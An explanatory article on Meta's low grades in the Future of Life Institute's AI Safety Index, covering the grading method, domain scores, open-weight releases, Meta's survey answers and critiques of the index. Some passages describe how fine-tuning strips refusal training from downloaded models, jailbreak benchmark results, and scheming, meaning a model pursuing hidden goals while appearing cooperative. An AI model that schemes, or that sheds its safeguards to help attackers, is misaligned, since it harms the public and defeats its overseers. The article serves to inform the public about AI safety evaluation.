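# Meta's low grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: the reasons, the responses and what Meta changed

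## How the index works and what grades Meta received

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report in which outside experts grade the safety practices of leading AI companies on a scale from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, has published four editions since December 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama AI models, finished last in the first edition with an F. It received a D in both July and December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026, when it placed fourth of nine companies.

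The stated aim of the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), was to encourage companies to develop AI responsibly by promoting transparency, praising good practice and pointing out gaps. FLI also campaigns, and its 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Since December 2025, the information it gives reviewers has included whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The grades come from outside reviewers, mostly academics, whom FLI selects.

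### How reviewers arrive at a grade

FLI's staff first choose a set of indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its models, and sort them into six domains. For each indicator, they then collect evidence from the companies' publications, benchmark results, news reports, other organisations' research and the companies' answers to an FLI survey. They put this evidence into grading sheets, which are tables organised by company with links to the sources.

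One entry that reviewers read in 2024 covered Meta's uplift trials, experiments that compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help. In a hacking challenge, 62 internal volunteers, half of them experts and half novices, worked first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another trial, Meta asked teams of two to spend six hours planning a chemical or biological attack. It gave the model to some teams, chosen at random, and had specialists judge the plans. Below this, FLI's staff noted that Meta's descriptions did not mention removing the model's safeguards before the trials, a step they considered critical for a model that anyone can download and alter. They also colour-coded some indicators to show which companies did better or worse. So the reviewers are independent, but FLI selects their evidence and partly interprets it before they start.

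Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain and can add a short justification. FLI asks them to grade against an absolute standard rather than on a curve, and it describes what each letter means. For risk assessment in 2024, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged. The instructions also said that industry leaders and larger companies should meet a higher standard. FLI therefore planned a small bonus for xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which would not have changed the ranking, but dropped it for simplicity.

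Reviewers weigh the indicators within a domain as they see fit. In 2024, for example, the transparency domain included Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist of 100 disclosures. Meta met 60 of them, compared with 51 for Anthropic, 49 for OpenAI and 47 for Google DeepMind, the only other companies with a result. Meta still scored zero for the domain, and reviewers objected to its lobbying and its leaders' dismissal of extreme risks.

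FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score. It uses the US grade-point scale, in which an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with plus and minus grades in between. Judging by the published results, a score earns the highest letter whose value it reaches, so a D- starts at 0.70, a D at 1.0 and a D+ at 1.3. Not every reviewer grades every domain, though each domain had at least four graders in 2024. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed about Meta.

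The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that does careful work but publishes none of it will get much the same grade as one that does no such work. FLI also cannot check companies' statements and has to assume that they are true.

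### What the six domains cover

The risk assessment domain covers the tests a company has run on its current models. The main ones are dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The domain also includes uplift trials, which are meant to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. It also covers testing by outsiders before release and payments for reports of vulnerabilities.

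Safety frameworks are a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. They became a common standard through the Seoul commitments of May 2024, voluntary pledges that all six companies in the first index had signed. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in early 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, require stronger safeguards at high risk levels and say when the company would pause development. When FLI published its first grades in December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, and Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had not. Under FLI's description of the grades, a company could get a D with a framework still in development, but all three averaged 0.35, which means that most reviewers graded them below a D.

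The current harms domain covers how models behave in practice. It consists mainly of safety benchmark scores, but it also includes privacy, watermarking of AI-generated content and the protection of safeguards against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can adapt the model to a new job but can also weaken its safeguards. This item is awkward for Meta because its 2024 flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters (the "weights"), run it on their own machines and alter it. A developer can restrict or monitor fine-tuning if it keeps the weights private, but loses that control once they are public.

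The other three domains concern the company more than its models. Existential safety covers whether a company has a credible plan, and relevant research, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability covers legal structure and whistleblower protection. Information sharing, which FLI called transparency and communication in 2024, covers technical disclosure, incident reporting, voluntary commitments and what a company's leaders tell the public about extreme risks.

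### Meta's grades in the four editions

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Overall grade | F | D | D | D+ |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
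| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | F | D | D- | D+ |

The July 2026 grades were the latest as of 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed that edition as current.

FLI counts only an F as a failing grade, and Meta's overall grade was an F only once, though press and public discussion often treats all of these grades as failing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that failed in July 2026. xAI scored 0.65, the same score Meta received in the first edition.

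Meta's D+ is still a poor grade. Its score of 1.32 was about half of Anthropic's 2.66 and well below the 2.01 of Google DeepMind, which came third. But the grading is harsh even for the top companies, and none has ever received more than a C+ overall. Meta has received only Fs in existential safety, but other companies' grades in that category are also low, and the best in July 2026 was a D+.

### How close the first F was to a D-

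FLI published numbers as well as letters for each domain in December 2024, so it is possible to rework Meta's score. Meta received 1.50 for risk assessment, 1.18 for current harms, 0.35 for safety frameworks, 0.17 for existential safety, 0.80 for governance and 0 for transparency:

(1.50 + 1.18 + 0.35 + 0.17 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 6 = 4.00 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67

The reported score is 0.65. Rounding in the domain scores could shift the mean by at most 0.005, too little to explain the gap, and FLI gives no other reason. Zhipu AI's score has a similar discrepancy (1.11 reported, about 1.13 by the same calculation), while the other four companies' scores match. Meta's letter grade is the same either way, because both figures are below the 0.70 needed for a D-.

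Meta narrowly missed a D-, though. A D in transparency, worth 1.0, would have raised its total to 5.00 and its mean to 0.83, a D-. Even a 0.2 in that domain would have been enough based on the published domain scores, or a 0.3 based on FLI's total.

Transparency scores also determined which company came last. xAI, one place above Meta with an overall score of 0.75, scored 0 for risk assessment, 1.00 for current harms, 0.35 for safety frameworks, 0.35 for existential safety and 0.57 for governance. Across those five domains, xAI averaged 0.45 and Meta 0.80. But xAI's transparency score of 2.23, the highest of the six companies, put it ahead of Meta overall. With a D in transparency, Meta would have finished fifth.

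Meta's zero may not have come entirely from the reviewers' grades. FLI deducted marks in this domain from companies that did not engage with its survey, and it listed Meta as not engaged. The report describes the deduction in one place as a grade step, normally about a third of a letter, and in the instructions to reviewers as a grade point, which would be a whole letter. FLI does not say whether Meta's published zero already includes the deduction. If it does not, every reviewer who graded the domain gave Meta an F. If it does, some reviewers may have given Meta a higher grade, since the deduction alone could have turned a D- into an F.

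Meta's first grade, an F, is best read as a score on the border between an F and a D-. A D- and fifth place out of six would still have been a weak result, and Meta's scores for safety frameworks and existential safety were close to zero without any deduction.

### Comparing one edition with another

Meta's score has roughly doubled since 2024, from 0.65 to 1.32. Some of the increase may reflect changes in the index, because FLI has altered the indicators, the panel and the list of companies for each new edition.

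The number of indicators fell from 42 to 33, then rose to 35 and 37. The biggest change came after the first edition, when FLI dropped items such as carbon offsets, on which Meta had done well, and the Stanford transparency checklist. FLI has also moved evidence between domains. Lobbying on safety rules counted towards transparency in 2024, governance in July 2025 and information sharing from December 2025. Between the July and December 2025 editions, Meta's governance grade rose from D- to D and its information-sharing grade fell from D to D-. Moving Meta's poor lobbying record from one domain to the other could explain both changes, but FLI also added three other indicators to information sharing at the same time, and reviewers may have changed their minds.

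The panel had seven members in 2024, then six, eight and seven in the next three editions. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh graded only the first edition. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined for the second. The online version of the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), lists Sharon Li and Yi Zeng as new members. By July 2026, Robert Trager had joined, and Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on all four panels.

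Small changes in the score mean little because there are so few graders. If four people grade a domain and one of them changes a company's grade by a full letter, the domain score changes by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. Meta's overall score rose by the same amount between July 2025 and December 2025, from 1.06 to 1.10.

The change in Meta's grades from December 2025 to July 2026 is the easiest to interpret because the index changed little. FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. Six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. Meta's grades fell in current harms and rose in every other domain except existential safety. The gain of 0.22 is more than one reviewer changing their mind about one domain would normally produce, but it does not by itself show whether Meta's practices or its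 disclosures improved.

Ranks are harder to compare across editions than scores because FLI added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Each entered below Meta. Among the six companies in the first edition, Meta placed sixth, fifth, sixth and fourth over the four editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked Meta sixth of eight, which again put it last among the original six. Meta's later rise to fourth owed much to falling scores at two rivals. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and Zhipu AI, by then called Z.ai, fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta would have placed fourth in July 2026 even with its old score of 1.10.

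## Why the reviewers marked Meta down

In December 2024, the reviewers criticized Meta most strongly for releasing the weights of its most capable model, Llama 3.1 405B, which can't be undone, with little evidence that the model was safe. Meta had tested for fewer dangers than its main rivals had. It had published no safety framework and no plan for controlling more capable systems. Its chief AI scientist ridiculed fears of catastrophe, and the company lobbied against laws that would have imposed outside checks.

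The Future of Life Institute's published summaries of the reviewers' comments give the panel's main reasons, but not how much weight each reviewer gave any piece of evidence.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Meta's best grade in 2024 was a D+ for risk assessment, and the reviewers accepted that it had tested Llama 3.1 for dangerous capabilities before release. Its paper on Llama 3 reported that the models gave no significant help to participants in a hacking trial or to teams with low or moderate skills in a weapons trial.

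The hacking result is hard to interpret because everyone attempted one challenge without the model and then a different one with it. Practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the challenges could have hidden or exaggerated the model's effect. The weapons trial avoided this problem because Meta assigned the model to teams at random.

FLI's staff had a different objection, which was that Meta might have run its trial with the model's safeguards in place. Someone who downloads a model can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, so such a trial could understate the risk from the version a determined attacker would use. Anthropic's biology trial included a group that used Claude without its harmlessness training, and OpenAI had experts assess answers from a version of o1-preview without safety measures. Both companies kept their weights private, so they had less reason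 than Meta to test without safeguards.

The objection is weaker for hacking than for weapons. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta ran CyberSecEval 3, its suite of cybersecurity tests, on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse. The institute found no similar statement about the chemical and biological tests.

The reviewers also named three threats that Meta had left unaddressed:

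- **Autonomy:** whether a model can carry out long tasks, or keep itself running, without human direction.
- **Scheming:** whether a model can pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Persuasion:** whether a model can manipulate people.

Google DeepMind had tested for all three. Anthropic had tested for autonomy and, after release, partly for persuasion.

Meta also offered little evidence of outside scrutiny. Anthropic had given government safety institutes in the UK and US access to a model before release, and OpenAI had brought in the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR. FLI found only a general statement from Meta about working with internal and external experts. Meta paid for vulnerability reports only when they involved privacy problems, such as extracting training data, although it had promised the White House that it would encourage outsiders to find and report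 flaws.

These gaps probably mattered more than the design of the uplift trials. Google DeepMind had run experiments on persuasion but no uplift trial, yet scored 2.10 for risk assessment, compared with Meta's 1.50.

### The release of model weights

A language model learns to refuse harmful requests through training that adjusts its parameters, and more training can undo this. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. They can also run it without the filters that companies use to screen requests and answers on hosted models, and the developer cannot see what they ask.

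The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) pointed reviewers to work by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), who used an inexpensive form of fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model. It also cited Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the user does not intend it.

A release is also permanent. A company that hosts its own model can fix a newly discovered flaw, ban an abusive user or withdraw the model altogether. Meta can stop distributing a model, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Its tests before release therefore have to account for techniques nobody has invented yet, including better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities.

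In the current harms domain, the reviewers criticised Meta for letting malicious users strip out safeguards in this way. The benchmark results suggest that this criticism carried a lot of weight:

| December 2024 evidence | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AIR-Bench) | 59% | 63% |
| Trustworthiness score, out of 1 (TrustLLM) | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Violations under attack (Scale AI) | 10 | 67 |
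| Successful jailbreaks per request (Gray Swan) | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Reviewers' score for current harms | 1.18 | 1.68 |

Llama 3.1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it did about as well as OpenAI's models on the other two benchmarks. Yet Meta scored half a point lower than OpenAI in the domain. This is most likely because Meta released the model's weights, which was the only criticism in the Future of Life Institute's summary of the domain that singled out Meta. Releasing the weights also makes the jailbreak results less reassuring, because an attacker can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards instead of using a jailbreak.

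The reviewers also marked Meta down on governance for releasing the weights of advanced models, which they said had enabled misuse and undermined accountability. In the clearest example in the grading sheet, Chinese researchers had built Llama models into military applications for the People's Liberation Army, which Meta's usage policy forbids. This shows that Meta could not enforce its own rules once the weights were public. FLI did not cite evidence that the applications had caused harm.

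Meta's structure gave the reviewers little reason to expect the company to put safety before profit. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controlled 61.1% of the shareholder votes, and attempts to change the voting structure had failed every year since 2014. FLI found no information about an internal body that reviewed the release of AI models, and Meta's Oversight Board appeared to deal only with social media policies. But founder control cannot be the whole explanation for Meta's D- in governance, because Google's founders also held a majority of votes and Google DeepMind got a D+.

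The reviewers noted that open release might reduce the risk of a few organisations gaining too much power, or of one group's values becoming permanently entrenched. They still gave Meta an F in existential safety.

### No framework and no plan for advanced AI

Meta received an F for safety frameworks because it had not published one by 27 November 2024, when FLI stopped collecting evidence. The deadline for its Seoul promise had not yet passed. xAI told FLI that it was writing a framework and had already set some thresholds, yet received the same 0.35 as Meta. Meta's F therefore reflects the lack of a document to assess more than a judgement on how it managed risk.

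The reviewers marked Meta down on existential safety because it had said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human abilities across most tasks, but had published no strategy for controlling it. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's material on "responsible AI" dealt with existing systems. Its lists of safety publications had two items under that heading and 19 under "integrity", many of them about problems on Meta's own products. The reviewers concluded that Meta had offered neither plans nor technical research on the risks of AGI.

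The conclusion about research may have been too strong, but the lack of a plan is harder to dispute. For the next edition, the Future of Life Institute used a count of papers that could help prevent extreme risks, compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. He counted five from Meta in 2024, compared with 11 each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and seven from OpenAI. His definition was broad, though, and included work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta did less of this research than the leading companies, but it probably did some.

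### Leaders' statements and lobbying

Meta scored zero for transparency in large part because of its leaders' public statements. The grading sheet quoted Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, calling concerns about existential risk "preposterously ridiculous" and "fear-mongering". At a Senate hearing in September 2023, LeCun acknowledged that people would use AI for both good and bad ends but did not mention catastrophic risks. FLI found no public warning about such risks from Zuckerberg. Meta was also the only US company in the index with no leader who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

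The reviewers' other main complaint was Meta's lobbying. Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest AI models, arguing that the bill's requirements were too broad. In 2022 and 2023, it had lobbied EU institutions to limit the AI Act's obligations on general-purpose models and to exempt open-source systems.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also opposed SB 1047 and lobbied on the AI Act, but they scored 0.88 and 1.13 in the same domain. Meta differed in its leaders' attitude to extreme risks. Under the Future of Life Institute's grading scale, a company earned a D if it opposed safety regulation and did not acknowledge catastrophic risks. It earned an F if it actively tried to block regulation and disparaged concerns about those risks. Meta's record, as the grading sheet presented it, was close to the criteria for an F.

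The grading scale also helps explain how Meta could score zero despite meeting more of Stanford's transparency criteria than its rivals. The descriptions of an A, B and C mentioned transparency, but those of a D and an F covered only regulation and attitudes to risk. The grade was partly a judgement on Meta's opinions and politics, so a reader who shares LeCun's view of the risks would have little reason to accept it as a measure of openness.

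### What the July 2025 edition changed

The case against Meta on risk assessment grew stronger in July 2025. Meta reported testing its new flagship, Llama 4 Maverick, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it published no numerical results and almost no detail. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial, no testing by outsiders before release and no tests for scheming or for the ability to speed up AI research. Meta again did not say whether it had tested a version without safeguards.

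The section on these risks took up about one page of Meta's 14.5-page model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. Anthropic's equivalent ran to 36 pages, though page counts are a crude measure of disclosure. Meta also disclosed less about the dangers of Llama 4 than it had about those of Llama 3.1. The domain covered only current flagship models, so the earlier trials no longer counted towards Meta's score, which fell from 1.50 to 1.0.

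Meta's score for current harms rose from 1.18 to 1.65, even though the reviewers repeated their criticism of open weights and extended it to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. They also credited all three companies for letting people run models on their own machines, which offers the best privacy. Some of the new security results were poor. Automated attacks by Cisco researchers succeeded against Llama 3.1 405B on 96% of 50 harmful prompts, although the same model had resisted jailbreaks well in the 2024 tests. Its apparent robustness evidently depended heavily on the method of attack.

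Publishing a framework raised Meta's grade in that domain from F to D+. The reviewers praised the framework's provisions for monitoring and for working out how attacks might happen. SaferAI, a nonprofit that analysed the frameworks for the index, scored Meta's at 26%, above Google DeepMind's 22% but below Anthropic's 36%. Meta's lowest score was 15%, for risk governance. The reviewers' main objections were that every company's framework covered too few risks, had too little outside oversight and set no precise conditions for pausing development.

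Whistleblowing became a larger part of the governance grade. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies against international standards, and Meta averaged 2.44 out of 10, the same as Anthropic and more than Google DeepMind. But Meta scored zero on provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting staff who report that the company has broken its own safety framework.

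The reviewers also flagged Meta for past retaliation against employees who raised concerns. The grading sheet described Meta's use of a non-disparagement clause to obtain an arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir. It also cited a US labour judge's 2024 ruling that Meta's severance agreements with more than 7,000 laid-off workers were unlawfully broad. The grading sheet did not link any of these cases to the safety testing of Llama, so they are indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an AI researcher with a safety concern.

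FLI added Meta's support for a federal override of state AI laws to the lobbying record, along with opposition to New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. The evidence on the RAISE Act was less direct because it came from letters and statements by groups with ties to Meta. On information sharing, the reviewers again marked Meta down because its leaders played down extreme risks. They also noted that Meta and xAI were the only G7-based companies that had not submitted a risk management report to the G7's voluntary scheme.

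In the July edition, which included advice for each company, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told Meta to publish its whistleblowing policy in full, do more risk assessment and publish the results, and invest much more in technical safety research, especially tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive fine-tuning. The recommendation on safeguards addressed the central objection to Llama without asking Meta to stop releasing weights. FLI said companies could improve their scores with "relatively modest effort", but that describes publishing a policy much better than developing tamper-resistant safeguards, which is an open research problem.

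### What the December 2025 edition changed

By December, FLI had come closer to questioning open release itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025) urged Meta to build a culture that took severe risks more seriously and to be more cautious about releasing weights. Its recommendations for Meta no longer mentioned tamper-resistant safeguards.

The complaints about thin testing and whistleblower protection remained. FLI also called for internal oversight bodies with real power and clearer authority over decisions to develop and release models. It asked Meta to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and make its model cards more substantive. Meta was by then the only US company in the index that had not completed FLI's survey, after Anthropic and Google DeepMind both completed it for the first time.

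In December, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with only one improvement, publishing a safety framework with clear thresholds and methods for modelling risks. The July panel had already graded that framework, so the improvement was not new.

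## How Meta responded and what its defenders and the index's critics say

Meta appears never to have commented publicly on its grades. The closest thing to a direct reply is its answers to FLI's company survey, which it first completed in 2026. The case for its approach comes mostly from statements its leaders made elsewhere about open models and extreme risks. Mistral, a French competitor, complained most bluntly that the index treats open models unfairly.

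### Requests for comment

Meta did not respond when Time asked about its F in December 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI did not respond to Time either, so Meta's silence was not unusual.

A year later, Meta's silence was a little more noticeable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* listed Meta among six companies that had not immediately replied. Google DeepMind had sent a statement, and xAI what seemed to be an automated response, "Legacy media lies". Davies' *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* included statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nothing from Meta. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted Mistral's objections and nothing from Meta, though it did not say whether Axios had asked Meta for comment.

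### Meta's answers to the survey

FLI's survey lets companies describe practices they have not published. In 2024, Meta pointed FLI to public sources instead of completing the survey, and by December 2025 it was the only one of the five US companies still not taking part (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Meta took part in 2026, but xAI, which had answered the earlier surveys, did not.

The 2026 survey had 34 questions, mostly multiple choice, on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety planning. Companies could skip questions.

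Meta's most informative answer was about outside testing. It said it had commissioned tests of its most capable model before release and named the testers. Apollo Research had looked for deception and loss of control, and Irregular had tested hacking skills. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design had worked on biological risks. Scale AI had tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI had tried to jailbreak it. FLI had found no outside testing of Llama 4.

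But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, and Scale AI does not fit that description. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. FLI also asked companies to describe their ties to each tester, and it published answers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not from Meta.

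Meta said its full whistleblowing policy was available only to staff, with a summary in its public code of conduct. It said the people who handle reports could investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without approval. It also said the policy covered violations of its safety framework, but in another answer it said it was still "developing further protocols" for reporting them. Under those protocols, all reports would go to an internal governance body, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, Wang, who runs the division that staff would most likely be complaining about.

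Several of Meta's other answers lacked detail. Meta named its safety teams but left out the staff numbers FLI had requested. It said most of its safety framework was in operation but didn't specify which parts were not. Anthropic gave the same incomplete answer. When FLI asked for a plan to keep AGI safe and controllable, Meta linked to the framework, but the reviewers still gave Meta an F for existential safety.

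Meta said it had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety tests. This is useful to know because changes made after testing can make the results unreliable. Google DeepMind acknowledged making minor changes after its tests.

### Openness as a safeguard

Mark Zuckerberg made Meta's main case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published in July 2024 with the release of Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would be safer because many outsiders could examine them. He also argued that large institutions could use open models to keep smaller bad actors in check, and that closed models would leave power with a few companies. In a podcast interview that year, which FLI's grading sheet quotes, he said he worried more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a government or a company.

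Some of the index's reviewers accepted that openness might limit concentrations of power. Axios reported a similar argument from Mistral in 2026: "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power."

The point about scrutiny has some merit, because companies with closed models restrict what outside testers can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release test results are confidential or need its approval. Google DeepMind said it had the final say over what its model cards reported. Anyone can test a downloaded model and publish the results without permission, and FLI has used such research as evidence against Meta.

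Open weights are much harder to inspect than open-source software, though. A programmer can read source code, find the line that causes a fault and fix it, but even experts can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, told Time that developers were building "giant black boxes" and that it did not seem possible to give quantitative guarantees about their safety. Outsiders can still find flaws by experiment, but Meta cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

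Zuckerberg's argument about large institutions is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. A government or a large company may be able to use AI to find and patch software flaws faster than a small group can exploit them. It is much less clear that more computing power would stop a small group from releasing a pathogen.

Open release also spreads power less than the essay suggests. People who download a model can use it, but few can afford to train its successor, and the developer can keep that successor closed. Meta did so with its 2026 flagship, and Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, counted Meta among the companies with closed models. Meta's openness therefore limited the concentration of power only while Meta chose to keep releasing its models openly.

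### The dispute over marginal risk

A second defence of open weights concerns marginal risk. In his essay, Zuckerberg proposed judging a model by whether it gives people more help in doing harm than they could quickly find with a search engine. By that standard, releasing a model that only repeats instructions already online adds little risk.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This gave Meta significant support on whether the government should restrict releases, but FLI's reviewers were grading how carefully each company had assessed its own models, which a company can do poorly even if it is entitled to release them.

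The marginal-risk argument depends on evidence like Meta's uplift trials for Llama 3.1, which found no significant uplift. But that result applies to a 2024 model. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that none of the nine companies had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed, so claims about the marginal risk of newer models rest on less direct evidence.

Some of the newer evidence supports open release. OpenAI told FLI that it had fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, on biological and hacking tasks to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. In its 2025 paper, OpenAI reported that the altered model was still weaker than o3, one of its closed models, and added at most slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. This suggests that a capable open model can have a low marginal risk. It also shows that a developer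 can test what a model could do after an attacker alters it, a danger FLI thought Meta's trials might have missed.

Evidence from 2026 counts against the comparison with a search engine. The Future of Life Institute cited Anthropic's report that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits, in some cases for under $50 a run. Nobody could have found those vulnerabilities with a search engine. Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, which it could not have done after publishing the weights. The comparison made sense for models that mostly repeated known information, but it is a poor one for models that can discover new attacks.

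The baseline also changes with each release. Once one company has released a capable open model, the next can say its own model adds little to what is already available. Each release might look harmless compared with the last, even as the total risk rises.

### LeCun's case against planning for AGI

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. If he is right, much of the index's existential safety domain would be premature, because a company cannot usefully plan to control a system whose design nobody knows yet.

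The argument that superintelligence is too remote to plan for is a weak defence of Meta, which says it is building superintelligence and named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. LeCun's argument about motives also doesn't cover misuse, because a model with no desires of its own could still help someone build a weapon.

Wang, Meta's current AI chief, made that point himself before joining the company, warning in a paper he co-wrote that superintelligence could enable "rogue actors to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure". Zuckerberg's position in 2024 was somewhere between the two. He said it made sense for worried people to focus on bioweapons, but described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks".

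The underlying disagreement is about who has to prove what. Russell wants companies to show that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. In comments that Davies quoted, he wrote that companies instead admit the risk could be as high as one in three. Russell's demand is reasonable if the systems companies are building could escape human control. LeCun would say that current designs cannot, so Russell's standard does not apply to them. Meta's F in existential safety rests on the assumption that Russell is closer to the truth.

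### How commentators read the grades

The reviewers who spoke publicly attributed Meta's first grade to its failure to do fairly easy things. Tegan Maharaj told Time that some companies were "not even doing the basics" and that Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI could improve their risk assessments by adopting existing guidelines.

Press coverage has sometimes made Meta look worse than the index did. The headline of Kulp's December 2025 article said Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned "some of the worst grades possible" on an "existential safety index". Existential safety is only one of the index's six domains, and every company got a D or an F in it. Meta's overall grade was a D.

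By July 2026 Meta was no longer the obvious example of a poor performer. Axios noted its rise to fourth place but led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Sabina Nong, who led FLI's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Meta and Google DeepMind had abandoned theirs entirely.

### Objections to the index

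**FLI is an advocacy group.** On its home page, the Future of Life Institute describes its work as "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index alongside its campaigns. Its president, Max Tegmark, invited the members of the first panel. Axios pointed out that several of the 2026 reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. David Krueger, for example, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the index has used as evidence about companies' leaders. The index also asks reviewers to consider whether companies have endorsed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which FLI organised.

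That last item is hard to defend, but it does not seem to have affected the results much. Z.ai got a D for information sharing in July 2026 even though its chief executive signed the statement, while Anthropic got a B+ without any of its corporate leaders signing.

The existential safety domain matters more because it is where worried experts and sceptics would be most likely to grade differently. Without it, Meta would have scored about 0.75 in December 2024, a D- instead of an F, but would still have come last. FLI's July 2026 report gave letter grades for the domains but no numerical scores, so Meta's overall score without existential safety can only be narrowed to between 1.45 and 1.58, which would still be a D+ and fourth place. The panel's views about extreme risks may well have lowered Meta's grade from a D- to an F in the first edition, but they do not explain its low grade in the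 latest one.

FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It could answer the objection better by adding a few respected sceptics to the panel.

**The index penalises open models.** Mistral made this complaint, Axios reported, and said businesses using its models could add the safety controls they needed. Meta scored half a point below OpenAI for current harms in 2024, which offers some support for the complaint. If openness explains that whole gap, it lowered Meta's overall score by about 0.08, just enough to turn a D- into an F.

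The July 2026 results do not show a large penalty for releasing open weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which release open-weight models, got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, with closed models, got a D- and an F. Mistral's last place also has explanations that don't follow from releasing weights. It performed poorly on safety benchmarks, did not answer the survey and had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Tegmark and Nong cautioned Krishan against reading the ranking as a contest between open and closed companies.

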